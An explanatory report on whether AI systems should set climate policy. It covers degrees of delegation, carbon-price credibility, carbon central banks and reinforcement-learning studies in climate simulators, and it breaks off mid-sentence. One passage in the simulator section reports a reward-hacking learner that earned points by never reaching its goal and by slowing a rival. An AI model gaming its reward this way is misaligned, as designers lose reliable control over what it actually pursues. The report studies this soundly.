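# Asking AI systems to set climate policy: the proposal, the objections and the disputed science

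## What would it mean for an AI system to set climate policy?

Climate policy consists of the laws, taxes and public spending that governments use to cut greenhouse gas emissions and prepare for the warming they do not prevent. Elected politicians make the main choices, with support from officials and scientific advisers. A newer idea is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should make some of those choices instead. The system might only propose next year's carbon tax for parliament to vote on, or it might set the tax itself and leave parliament no say. People arguing about "AI running climate policy" may have different versions in mind, so it helps to specify first what a government would hand over.

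The easiest decision to picture is setting a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. A government can set the price directly, as a tax, or it can cap total emissions, issue permits up to the cap and let companies trade them, so that trading determines the price. A tax fixes the price but leaves total emissions uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. Subsidies make alternatives such as heat pumps or solar panels cheaper instead of making emissions more expensive.

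Those are single numbers for a whole economy. Choosing sites for power plants takes thousands of local decisions, and neighbours may challenge each one in court. A 2022 German law requires 2% of the national territory to host wind turbines by 2032, up from about 0.5%, according to *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), a study of how German citizens judge the use of AI in energy planning. Adaptation spending, the money for living with a warmer climate, also involves local choices, such as whether to fund a sea wall for one town or irrigation for another district.

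### Four degrees of delegation

Take one decision, the carbon tax that a country will charge next year, and suppose that it now stands at $50 a tonne. (The numbers here are invented.)

When an AI system only forecasts, the finance ministry asks it what would happen at different carbon tax rates. The system estimates how much a tax of $60 would cut emissions and raise the price of petrol, but ministers still have to choose the rate.

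When the system recommends a policy, it returns a single price, say $72. Ministers keep the formal power to adopt, change or reject it, but a minister who departs from a published figure will have to explain why, and one who is short of time may never examine how it was reached. Asking for a recommendation also creates a new task, because a person must specify what "best" means before the system can pick the best price.

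The next step beyond a recommendation is to let the system set the price, subject to a veto. The $72 tax takes effect on 1 January unless officials object by a deadline. If nobody acts, the tax now rises to $72 instead of staying at $50. How much control officials keep depends on details such as how many days they have to object, whether they employ anyone able to check the calculation, and which price applies if they do object.

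Without a veto, ministers can stop the $72 from taking effect only by repealing the law that gave the system its power.

In the strict sense, delegation means giving a system the power to decide, so it applies only when the system can set a carbon price without a person's approval. Forecasts and recommendations are advice. Real arrangements could divide the decision between people and the system. A parliament might set a range of $50 to $90 and let the system adjust the tax within it, or choose an emissions target and delegate only the price needed to reach it.

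### The kinds of system that could fill each role

One candidate, the integrated assessment model, is decades old and need not involve AI. It is a computer model that links the economy, energy use, emissions and climate, and economists use it to compare policies. In each simulated period, the economy produces goods and burns fuel, which adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the climate part of the model calculates the resulting warming. A formula called the damage function then converts the warming into lost income, and the economy starts the next period poorer by that amount. Raising the carbon price in the model changes energy use and every later step, so the model is well suited to the forecasting degree.

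The same model can also yield a recommendation, by way of the social cost of carbon: the estimated money value today of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. To find it, economists run the model twice, identically except for one extra tonne of carbon dioxide this year. The second run comes out very slightly warmer, and so very slightly poorer, in the years that follow. Write ΔD(t) for the extra loss t years from now and r for the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs shrink when people compare them with present ones. Then:

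SCC = Σ ΔD(t) / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 2%, a loss of $100 fifty years from now counts as about $37 today. A common economic argument holds that the carbon tax on a tonne of emissions should equal the total discounted harm that tonne causes, so that whoever emits it pays for the harm.

Other systems search for a policy by trying to maximize an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. One formula might add up people's consumption over the next century, giving less weight to later years. Another might subtract points for every tonne emitted above a national target. The two could easily produce different taxes from the same model of the world.

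Reinforcement learning is one way to run the search. It trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total score. For the carbon tax, the program would choose a price for the first simulated year, receive the resulting emissions and incomes, choose a price for the second year, and continue to the end of the century. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, and the simulation repeats many thousands of times. Researchers have tried this in simulators. The result is a rule that returns a price for a given state of the economy, rather than a single fixed price. This suits a system that sets the tax every year, with or without a veto. But the program learns only from the simulator, which may itself be an integrated assessment model, so an error in the damage function carries over into the rule.

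A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and can act through software tools. It could summarise studies for a ministry, recommend a tax and draft the memo defending it. With the right tools, it could also run an economic model or file the order that changes the tax. However, it does not come with an agreed objective function for climate policy, and its answers vary. Rob Wilby, a professor at Loughborough University, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of experienced practitioners on examples from Ghana, Bangladesh and Britain. In his seminar *Can ChatGPT do my climate job?* at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, he argued that users need a whole set of outputs to see the range of answers to one question, much as climate scientists run many projections. He also proposed a checklist for using language models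 to allocate adaptation money, which could amount to billions of dollars. If a ministry asked a language model for a carbon price ten times and got ten different prices, it would still need a person or a further rule to choose one.

Each of these systems could be used at different degrees of delegation. If a law pegged the carbon tax to the output of a thirty-year-old economic model and gave no one a veto, that would be full delegation, though few people would call the program AI. Even the most capable language model is only an adviser if the minister is free to ignore its recommendations.

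### What governments and negotiators use now

AI is already widely used for forecasting. An October 2026 AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described programs that predict cloud cover and wind so that companies can estimate their solar and wind output, and others that help grid operators cope with changes in that output. Google says one of its systems forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in more than 150 countries. Climate TRACE, a project that uses satellites and AI to track emissions, has supplied inventories to cities. Its co-founder Gavin McCormick, who has an interest in saying so, says many of those cities can now write a climate plan that they could not have written before. An inventory does not set policy, but it affects what a city council believes it has to cut.

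Governments can also get help estimating a policy's effects before they adopt it. In June 2025 the UN climate secretariat launched an interface to an economic model, aimed particularly at developing countries, as reported in Sustainability Online's *UN Climate Change launches new digital modelling interface*. The interface is meant to inform policy, and it derives more from the older economic tools than from the language models.

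Participants in UN climate negotiations have so far used language models mainly to find and compare documents. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the secretariat gave participants an improved version of AskUNFCCC, an assistant that finds official documents and meeting times. The Turkish news report *COP31'de katılımcılar için yapay zeka destekli AskUNFCCC asistanı kullanıma sunuldu* dates its first test to June 2025. A more ambitious tool, NegotiateCOP, searches the thousands of submissions that countries make to the UN process, compares their positions and identifies their "red lines". BMZ Digital's *Small delegations, big impact* presents it as help for countries that cannot send many negotiators.

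Identifying a country's red line takes more judgement than finding a timetable. The Irish Times described an app, offered around the same summit, that rates the strength of the language in countries' submissions and groups the countries by how far they agree. The newspaper warned that the app's unknown designers could nudge countries into alliances or opposing camps, though it gave no case of this happening. Delegates would still cast every vote, but if the worry is right, a tool used only for forecasting can influence an outcome before anyone has delegated decisions to it.

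The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, faces a related choice about how to use AI in its own work. More than 700 authors worked on its last full assessment, which runs to about 8,000 pages. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026), in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, consider using AI to find the studies, draft the synthesis and answer readers' questions. They think AI might summarise the literature very well and still make the reports less useful in diplomacy, because that usefulness comes from scientists and governments having argued their way to an agreed text. Any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI would need the consensus of the member governments. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Public mandate, private algorithms*, make the case for public climate services that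 use AI. Both papers are about who provides the knowledge for a decision, and neither proposes changing who makes it.

### WindGISKI and the line between advising and deciding

WindGISKI, a German research project that built an AI tool for finding land for wind turbines, is a well-documented example of the recommending degree. It ran from December 2021 to November 2024, funded by the federal environment ministry. According to the University of Oldenburg's *WindGISKI* project page, the developers divided Germany into tiles of 50 by 50 metres and trained a program to rate how suitable each one was. They planned to give the program about 100 features of the land, including ecological and social ones. Each area would get a score between 0 and 1, with an automatic 0 where the law or actual conditions rule out turbines, and the planner would see the areas that scored above a threshold.

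The developers had trouble deciding what the program should learn to predict. *Conflict-free planning*, an article from the L3S research centre in Hanover, quotes its researcher Daniel Gritzner, who was responsible for the AI model, as attributing this to "the lack of a measurable target value". Programs usually learn from good and bad examples. But because the law has changed, some existing wind farms would not get permission today, and an empty field could still be a good site, since the project assumed that good sites remained. The team would have liked to predict how fast or how probably a project would get built, but had no way to measure that across the country. On an early map of northern Schleswig-Holstein, made with incomplete data, the program mostly suggested enlarging existing wind farms. A carbon tax would raise the same difficulty more severely, because a program trained on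 past tax rates would learn what governments were able to get through parliament.

When the lawyer Katharina zu Solms-Laubach examined WindGISKI, it was still undecided whether the tool would only advise planners or come close to deciding for them. It might show planners every area above the threshold and let them choose, or it might select one area of the required size and pass it on as the most suitable, ready to go into the plan. The planner's job would be very different under the second design, even though the software would be nearly the same.

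A regional renewable-energy association that belonged to the WindGISKI project asked zu Solms-Laubach, among other things, how far planners could rely on the AI tool's results alone. In *Möglichkeit der rechtssicheren Anwendung des KI-Tools WindGISKI bei der Ausweisung von Flächen* (2024), she answered that planners must stay in control of the procedure. They need to be able to adjust the threshold by hand, change the criteria and their weights, and correct the facts. She preferred that the tool offer several suitable areas rather than one final choice. She considered it essential that the results come with documented reasons, including the age of the data, so that members of the public could work out why planners chose a site and whether the choice affected their rights. These conditions are fairly demanding, even though her client had good reason to want few of them. Her answer was partly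 a prediction, because the courts had not yet ruled on the new planning law.

WindGISKI ended as a demonstration version, and the University of Oldenburg team reported that a market-ready product would need further work. The team also concluded from six case studies of wind projects in five German states that even a finished tool could not guarantee faster building, because so much depends on whether local politicians, authorities and developers are willing and able to settle their conflicts after a site is chosen.

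No government in these cases handed over the decision itself. Lünich and colleagues call fully automated political decisions "highly unlikely" in democratic societies, but they assume this in passing and give no evidence. They study a hybrid arrangement in which AI supports political decision-makers. International texts are similarly limited. According to The Irish Times, the voluntary pledge on AI that Turkey drew up for COP31 credits the technology with speeding up the "implementation" of climate policy, which begins after somebody has chosen the policy. WAM's *COP31* (2026) describes guidance, launched at the summit on 13 November, that asks AI companies to assess how their systems affect the reliability of climate information. Such proposals seek better or safer advice. Full delegation would require a law under which, for example, next year's carbon tax could change without a minister's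 signature, and its supporters have to show why requiring the signature does more harm than good.

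## Why might a machine do better than elected governments?

A minister who introduces a carbon tax will face voters within a few years. Drivers pay more for petrol immediately, but most of the tax's benefits arrive long after the election. Economists call it political pandering when a government picks the policy voters like over the one it believes would serve them better. *The Committee on Climate Change*, a 2010 paper by McGregor, Swales and Winning on Britain's climate advisers, attributes this to voters having little reason to study every policy in detail, so a government seeking re-election gains more by following their beliefs than by correcting them. The simplest argument for letting an AI system set the tax is that it doesn't need votes. This argument assumes that the voters are mistaken, but a driver with no bus service may understand a fuel tax and still oppose it.

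An AI system might also be less susceptible to lobbying. A government may protect established energy companies from new competitors in return for political support. McGregor and colleagues point out that moving the decision to independent experts helps only partly, because regulators who deal with the same companies all the time can gradually adopt their views. A program has no campaign to fund and no prospect of a later job in the industry, but companies would still have reason to lobby the people who choose its data and objective function.

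A machine might also be able to consider more evidence than a minister, who cannot read a full IPCC assessment, let alone the studies behind it. *Will Our AI Overlords Solve Climate Change?*, an article from the American free-market think tank R Street, predicts that AI will produce detailed regional risk assessments with far less time and labour, and reduce the effect of analysts' biases on how they build models. It also rejects the idea of AI as a "silver bullet or oracle". These benefits are a good argument for using AI to improve the advice ministers get, but ministers could have all of them and keep the final say.

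Governments can also be slow to adjust policy. In the EU's carbon market, they handed out too many permits in the early years, and the surplus took a series of reforms to correct. CEDD's *Quelle régulation des émissions pour une Europe neutre en carbone ?* (2019), a note from the French government's advisory council on the economics of sustainable development, describes the 2018 reform as long and difficult. The council says that bringing a new sector into the market takes years of discussion because political choices and practical problems get tangled together. It also doubted that even the reformed market could absorb a shock like that of 2008. A program that recalculated the carbon price every month could respond to a recession before parliament had debated it. The EU already automates adjustments to a limited extent without AI, through a reserve that changes the supply of permits according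 to preset rules.

But speed has a drawback, because investors cannot plan around a carbon price that may change every month. The best-developed argument for taking carbon prices away from politicians is that doing so would make those prices harder to change.

### Why a firm may not believe a promised price

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to carry out later, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made this a central problem in the economics of government policy.

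Suppose a government promises a carbon price of $100 a tonne for 2040 (the numbers are again invented). A cement company could build a plant that cuts its emissions for $70 a tonne, of which $60 is for construction and $10 is for running the plant. If the company believes the promise, it builds the plant, because each tonne it cuts saves it $30.

But by 2040 the company will have already spent the $60, and it will run the plant at any carbon price above $10. The government could then lower the price to $40, which would reduce energy bills before an election and still keep this company's emissions down. The company can foresee this, so it compares the $70 cost of cutting a tonne with the $40 cost of emitting one and does not build the plant. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm, society has lost the chance to prevent that harm for $70.

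The company need not be certain that the government will go back on its word. Let p be the probability that the promise holds. The price the company expects is then

100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p

which exceeds $70 only when p is greater than one half. A company that merely wants to break even on average builds if it thinks the promise more likely than not to survive, and a cautious one would want better odds.

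Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem Kydland and Prescott found is surprising because it doesn't require bad politicians. It arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflict over goals. Hirth explains in a working paper how the problem arises with carbon taxes. Once companies have sunk their money into equipment, a higher tax reduces emissions less than it would have before, and reduces energy use more. A tax that was right for encouraging investment is therefore too high afterwards.

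Whether the temptation always runs downwards is less clear. McGregor and colleagues set out a formal model from the economists Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash, in which the government tries to maximize

W = s(P) + ν·t·E − λ·z(E)

Here s(P) is the benefit to consumers from buying energy at price P, t is the carbon tax, E is emissions (so t·E is the revenue), z(E) is the harm from pollution, and λ is the weight given to that harm. ν is the value of a dollar of tax revenue relative to a dollar left with consumers. The government sets t either before or after companies choose their technology. If ν equals 1, it sets the same tax either way. If ν is below 1, it will want to cut the tax after companies have invested, and if ν is above 1, it will want to raise it. The cement company's fear of $40 thus depends on the government caring more about energy bills than about revenue, which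 sounds plausible just before an election but less so in a budget crisis. McGregor and colleagues found it a little too simple to make everything depend on this one number.

France provides a real example of a broken promise. The *gilets jaunes* protests over fuel prices began in November 2018. In the 2019 budget, parliament suspended planned rises in the carbon part of fuel taxes until 2022, at the government's proposal, according to a finance committee record of the Assemblée nationale. The government was retreating under pressure, rather than lowering a tax because companies had already built their factories. But a company deciding whether to invest had much the same reason to doubt the next promise.

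### A central bank for carbon

Governments have faced this problem before with inflation. A government that promises stable prices is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boost to the economy. Because the public expects this, the cut raises inflation without providing the boost. One remedy is to give control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the average citizen does and whom ministers cannot easily overrule.

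In *Credible carbon policy* (2003), Helm, Hepburn and Mash proposed an energy or carbon agency on the same pattern. The companion working paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), describes an "environmental policymaker" as the counterpart of the strict central banker, who would act on a different λ from the rest of society in the formula above. Helm and his colleagues also considered other designs. An agency with an established reputation might receive the whole objective function and several policy instruments, while one without a reputation might control a single instrument. The weakest version would only monitor the government and publish recommendations. They expected it to "increase transparency and hence credibility, but not be wholly convincing", and thought it the most likely outcome for Britain.

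The economists Jacques Delpla and Christian Gollier later worked out a version for the EU, which Delpla summarised in a Worldcrunch opinion article, *A BCC is needed to keep CO2 emissions in check*. Their carbon central bank would be the only body that could issue emission permits in the EU. It would sell them at a fixed price to a limited number of companies, such as importers and mines, and publish a forecast of later prices. Elected politicians would give it the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 at the latest. If emissions fell too slowly, it would revise the price. An independent board would run the bank and report to the European Parliament.

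CEDD took the idea seriously and traced an earlier version, by Christian de Perthuis, to 2011. It also found that if the bank fixed the price path too rigidly, the path might legally count as a tax. The EU could not then delegate it to a non-political authority, and any reform would need the agreement of every member state. Yet a rigid path is what would persuade the cement company to build. The French think tank GenerationLibre (2024) was still calling for a carbon central bank five years later, and the EU has not created one.

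Britain adopted something close to the weak version. The Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Committee on Climate Change, a group of mostly academic experts who advise on national emissions limits and check the government's progress. McGregor and colleagues compared it with the committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England, and concluded that one was the "inverse" of the other. The government gives the Bank an inflation target and lets it choose the interest rate, whereas in climate policy the experts advise on the target and the government keeps control of taxes and regulations. The climate committee's remit did not include recommending which policy the government should use. McGregor and colleagues suggested that it might take control of a carbon tax, and they questioned how binding the emissions limits were. The committee was two years old when they wrote, so they could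 judge its design but had almost no record to test. It shows that a government will accept outside experts who advise and monitor, but that is weak evidence for how a body with power over the carbon price would fare.

### From an independent board to a machine

A carbon authority run by software would be easier to predict than a board whose future members have yet to be appointed. If the government published the program, a company could run it to see what carbon price it would set in 2040 under different conditions.

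The company, however, worries mainly about parliament. If a later parliament is more likely than not to switch the program off before 2040 and lower the price to $40, the company won't build the cement plant, even if the program would have kept the price at $100. Members of parliament will have the same reasons to want cheaper energy whether a board or a computer sets the price. They might even find software easier to overrule than a board, because a respected governor can embarrass the government by resigning in protest.

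The Bank of England's experience suggests that politicians can influence even a successful independent body simply by having the power to overrule it. British law lets the government instruct the Bank on interest rates in extreme circumstances, though no government had done so when McGregor and colleagues wrote. During the financial crisis the Bank cut its rate to 0.5% and began creating money to buy assets, although this raised the risk of missing its inflation target. McGregor and colleagues suggest that the Bank's rate-setters may have changed priorities partly because they expected the government to step in otherwise.

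A more awkward problem is that an optimizer could itself break the promise. Suppose parliament gives a program society's own objective function and has it recalculate the best price every January. By January 2040 the cement plant is standing, and the program takes it as given. If ν is below 1, a price below $100 now scores higher, so the program lowers the price. It breaks the promise by doing what its designers asked, and a more capable optimizer would only find the lower price more reliably. In a later chapter on tax policy, Kydland and Prescott described how solving the problem again after the first period, with past decisions taken as given, produces a plan that contradicts the original one.

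Parliament could forbid the program to revise the announced path, or have it put extra weight on emissions, like the strict central banker. Both would help, and neither needs AI. A law could also tie the price to a simple published formula. The harder any of these arrangements is to repeal, the more credible it is. If nobody could switch the program off, later parliaments would be completely bound by its decisions, including its errors.

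Helm and Hepburn proposed a way for governments to make a lasting commitment without any new authority, and McGregor and colleagues also describe it. The government auctions long-term contracts for future emissions cuts and pays when the company delivers them. In the cement example, a contract at $75 a tonne would be enough to get the plant built. To back out, a later government would have to break a contract with a company that can sue, which is harder than lowering a tax. The arrangement moves the risk from investors to taxpayers, but it shows that ordinary law can provide the commitment.

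Central banks also have an easier goal. The Bank of England's inflation target is a single number, 2%, and officials measure inflation every month. A national carbon authority could not be judged on temperature in the same way. Delpla puts France's share of world emissions at about 1% and Europe's at 10%, so the planet could keep warming even if a French authority did everything right. He and Gollier base their mandate on emissions because they are easier to measure. But a carbon price also affects heating bills, jobs and the security of energy supplies, and governments disagree about how much of one to give up for another. If parliament settled those trade-offs and set a path for emissions, the machine would only have to find the price that keeps emissions on that path, which a market in permits already does.

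### Would an emergency change the answer?

Some defenders of strong climate action are more concerned with survival than with investors' expectations. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) asks whether a climate crisis could make authoritarian power legitimate. He distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its citizens safe, including by ensuring access to food, water and shelter. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways that people can accept, which in many countries today means democracy and individual rights.

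Normally a government can both keep people safe and respect democracy and rights. When it cannot do both, Mittiga argues, safety comes first, because democracy and rights cannot last long without it. He points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when democracies delayed elections and restricted movement, yet most people did not conclude that their governments had become illegitimate. He thinks climate change is a worse threat. Voters or protesters have defeated even modest carbon taxes, for instance in Washington State. In his view, a government facing this emergency might be justified in creating a body that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He also imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" with power to change or strike down laws that make the crisis worse.

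He offers this as a warning about what delay may bring, and he suggests limits on emergency powers. They should be necessary, meaning that no other option would work at the required speed and scale. They should also have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis demands.

Mittiga is writing about human governments, and a machine with control of the carbon tax would have trouble passing his tests today. Giving it that control is hard to call necessary while governments have barely tried long-term carbon contracts or an independent authority, and no system has a record of setting a national carbon tax by which to judge its chance of success. The emergency argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument about time inconsistency. Emergency powers are easiest to defend when they are temporary, like those of the Roman dictators, which the Senate could review and renew,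 but the cement company needs a price it can rely on for decades.

Even for human rulers, the evidence that authoritarian power helps the climate is thin. Mittiga leaves this as an open empirical question. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, does not treat regime type as the main constraint, since interests that profit from carbon can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) describes a notable gap in research on climate politics under authoritarian rule. *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, a direct reply to Mittiga published by ZNetwork, reverses his diagnosis, blaming weak climate policy in the West on too little democracy. It is an opinion piece, but it exposes his assumption that voters are the ones blocking climate policy. If companies are blocking it instead, taking power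 away from voters would not remove the obstacle.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, takes the emergency argument to its extreme in his "Green Leviathan" scenario, where people who cannot restrain themselves hand their decisions to an AI system that governs the earth for the sake of the climate. Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, calls this science fiction and uses it to pose a dilemma. Leaving people to do as they like fails to protect the climate, while a system that coerces or quietly steers them might protect it but take away their freedom. He looks for a middle way, partly in European countries' mix of liberty and regulation and partly in a broader idea of freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives. A carbon tax restricts people much less than the Green Leviathan would, because drivers who pay it can still drive.

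In *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023), he and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who had published a limited defence of AI technocracy in 2020, treat the choice of who should govern as a dilemma between democracy and technocracy, or rule by experts. They ask where AI leaves the human experts, and they raise the problem of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. A carbon central bank is a compromise between democracy and technocracy, since elected politicians choose the goal and experts choose the means. The compromise fails if the AI system chooses the goal as well.

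### Is missing analysis the obstacle?

Samuel Dotson, who models energy systems at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks that proponents of AI have misread the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026), he argues that solar panels and wind turbines are already cheap, that there is no shortage of technical studies, and that fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will have caused most of the delay. He says new policy needs coalitions and public support, which take negotiation and patience. He warns that officials who let language models design policy could hide behind an "authoritative illusion" while dismissing the public's concerns.

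Dotson's view that politics is the obstacle is a strong reply to anyone who thinks ministers would act if they had better analysis. It is a weaker reply to people who point to elections and lobbying, because they agree with him and want to take the decision away from politicians for that reason. But only politicians can transfer that decision. A parliament under the influence of fossil fuel companies has the most to gain from giving it up and is the least likely to pass the law. McGregor and colleagues call the government's position a catch-22, because delegation lets it escape blame for an unpopular tax but also means giving up control. They thought it highly unlikely that any government would hand over climate decisions in full.

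Delegating climate policy to an AI system makes most sense when a majority supports strong policy but expects to lose power soon. That majority could pass one law to delegate the policy, instead of having to win a vote on it in every budget. Its opponents would inherit a carbon price they had never agreed to, and would have a strong reason to repeal it.

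## How do algorithms search for a climate policy, and what have they found?

A program given legal control of a carbon tax would still have to work out what rate to set. It could test a thousand different taxes over the years to 2060 in a simulator, but not in a real country, which lives through those years only once. The algorithms in the studies below have chosen climate policies only for simulated worlds.

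The search uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The algorithm receives the state of the simulated world, such as the temperature, emissions and electricity price in 2025, and picks a carbon price, say $50 a tonne. The simulator advances five years and returns a new state and a score, which the algorithm uses to adjust how it chooses. After the final year, the simulation starts again from 2025.

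A carbon price may lose points now and earn them decades later, so the score for a single step is a poor guide. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the total instead:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the score for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, while γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and makes the best choices it knows of afterwards. After each step it compares that estimate with

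r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the score it has just received plus the best estimate for the state it has now reached. Suppose the program rated a $50 price in 2025 at −0.90. It tries the price, scores −0.10 for the first five years and arrives in a state whose best action it rates at −0.70. If γ is 1, the new evidence points to −0.80, so the program raises its estimate towards that figure.

The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes one at random, because otherwise it would never learn more about prices it had rated badly early on. No table could list every combination of temperature and income, so "deep" reinforcement learning uses a neural network to produce the estimates.

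Other algorithms choose a whole path of prices up to 2060, run the simulation to the end, and use the total score to choose another path. This is simpler, but a path fixed in advance cannot change if something unexpected happens in 2040.

### A world of three numbers

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, knew of no earlier attempt to apply deep reinforcement learning to models of this kind. The smaller of their two models, AYS, describes the whole world with three variables. A is the excess carbon in the air, Y is yearly economic output and S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. They change over time as follows:

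dA/dt = E − A/τ_A

dY/dt = βY − θAY

dS/dt = R − S/τ_S

In the model, emissions add carbon to the air, and natural processes slowly remove it. The economy grows by 3% a year, minus a loss that rises with the carbon in the air. Producing renewable energy builds up knowledge, which fades if nobody uses it. More knowledge makes renewables cheaper, so they replace fossil fuels and emissions fall.

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), the model starts with 240 billion tonnes of excess carbon and $70 trillion of output. With no policy, it drifts towards a "black" end state with 350 billion tonnes, no renewable knowledge and output stuck at about $48 trillion, because climate losses at that level of carbon cancel all growth. In the "green" end state, there is no excess carbon and output grows for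 ever, which is unrealistic. A run ends in failure if carbon passes 345 billion tonnes or output falls below $40 trillion.

Each simulated year, the program can do nothing, halve the economy's growth rate, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both. Strnad and colleagues describe their options as a carbon tax, a renewable subsidy and combinations of these. Either way, the program chooses when each policy is on but not how strong it is, so it can't choose between a carbon tax of $50 and one of $90.

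Strnad and colleagues found that success depended on the timing of the mix of tax and subsidy. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a master's thesis at University College London, Wolf also got programs to reach a carbon-free future, but not from every starting point. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), by Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, tested four learning algorithms with three scoring formulas. The first formula rewarded distance from the failure boundaries. The second halved that reward when one policy was in force and cut it by three quarters when both were, to represent the cost of governing. The third gave one point for reaching the green state, deducted one for crossing a boundary and gave nothing otherwise.

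The formulas produced noticeably different strategies. When the formula deducted points for using policies, the program did nothing as often as it could. It still took strong action at the start, despite the deductions, and over the first 50 steps its mix of actions was the same under all three formulas, with both policies in force about three quarters of the time. Wolf and colleagues relate this to the general case for acting early. They also explain that some starting points seem hopeless because, if the economy grows quickly before renewable knowledge has built up, fossil fuels supply the extra energy and carbon crosses the boundary before any available policy can stop it. This result follows from the modellers' three equations, so it is better evidence about AYS than about the Earth.

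Each of these programs set policy for the whole world. Rudd-Jones and colleagues instead divided the world among several learners, each with its own economy but sharing one atmosphere. When every learner received the same reward for staying away from the boundaries, groups of six or eight reached the green state in 90% to 94% of runs after long training. In tests with two learners, success was much rarer when one was rewarded only for economic output. When one was rewarded for adding carbon to the air, an extreme case that the researchers call slightly unrealistic, its actions outweighed whatever the other did.

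A shared goal did not always lead the economies to the green state either. In another test, the researchers shielded one of two economies from climate damage but kept the same scoring formula for both. The shielded economy collected more reward than its neighbour, and the pair reached the green state less often. The shielded learner had little information showing that its emissions did harm.

The competitive runs also produced a small example of reward hacking, in which a program collects points in a way its designers did not intend. One learner was supposed to head for the green state, but because later rewards were not discounted, it could earn more by never arriving. It slowed down its carbon-maximizing rival and kept collecting points each year. The researchers solved this by discounting later rewards. They could see what had gone wrong in a model with three variables, but this is harder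 in a simulator with thousands.

### Regions that bargain

The learners in that experiment could not make offers or punish each other, but RICE-N, a larger simulator, allows both. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, built it on RICE, an established integrated assessment model that divides the world into regions. With no world government to enforce anything, each region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge. Its score depends on its own people's consumption.

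The regions negotiate every five simulated years, before they produce and trade. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two procedures that Zhang and colleagues compared. In Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region what emissions cut it promises and what cut it wants in return. If a region agrees to cut 30% in one deal and 35% in another, it must make the larger cut. In the Basic Club, a region proposes a common minimum cut, say 50%, and the regions that accept form a club. A region outside the club that cuts only 20% pays a tariff proportional to the 30-percentage-point gap.

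Zhang and colleagues report that both procedures significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, with a small drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. The club also remained stable in the set-ups they tested. Self-interested learners cut emissions here because a tariff made it costly not to, whereas the AYS learners had no way to impose one.

The Basic Club came out of a competition to design negotiation rules for RICE-N. The winning entry, *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), borrowed from the EU's plan to charge importers for carbon. Two of the several variants the team compared ended about 1°C apart, and the team did not believe that the difference in their economic scores reflected the damage from that much extra warming. The fault lay in the simulator's damage function, whose shape economists dispute.

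*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds three cautions. Reinforcement learning lacks the older RICE solution method's mathematical guarantee of finding the best answer available in the model, and it can give different answers from one run to the next. A uniform border tariff could also act as a carbon tax on poorer regions unless richer ones share money or technology with them. Finally, regions in RICE-N keep to a rate once they have accepted it, whereas France suspended its planned tax rises within months of the *gilets jaunes* protests.

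RICE-N tests rules that human negotiators might adopt, rather than choosing a policy itself. JUSTICE, a related system by Biswas and colleagues (2025) that the survey also describes, scores 57 regions jointly on temperature and economic output. It trains a policy for each of a hundred weightings of the two, then discards any policy that another one beats on both. The remaining policies are meant to inform a choice that a person still has to make.

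### Seven methods, one carbon price

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to delegating the carbon tax to a program. It connected search algorithms to GCAM, a detailed integrated assessment model that links energy, water, land, the economy and the climate. The algorithms set one carbon price for the whole world in seven five-year steps from 2025 to 2060. The interface also has controls for subsidies, closing coal plants and removing carbon from the air, but they were not connected to anything in this study.

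At each step the algorithm gives a number a between 0 and 1, which the software converts into a price per tonne:

p = 1000 × (e^(3a) − 1) / (e³ − 1)

rounded to a whole number. Because of the curve, a = 0.5 gives a price of 182 rather than 500, so half of the range covers fairly low prices, where small differences probably matter more. The units are uncertain. GCAM's carbon market uses 1990 dollars, the interface does not adjust for inflation, and the researchers had not independently checked the currency of the underlying data.

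The score for each step is a weighted sum of four penalties:

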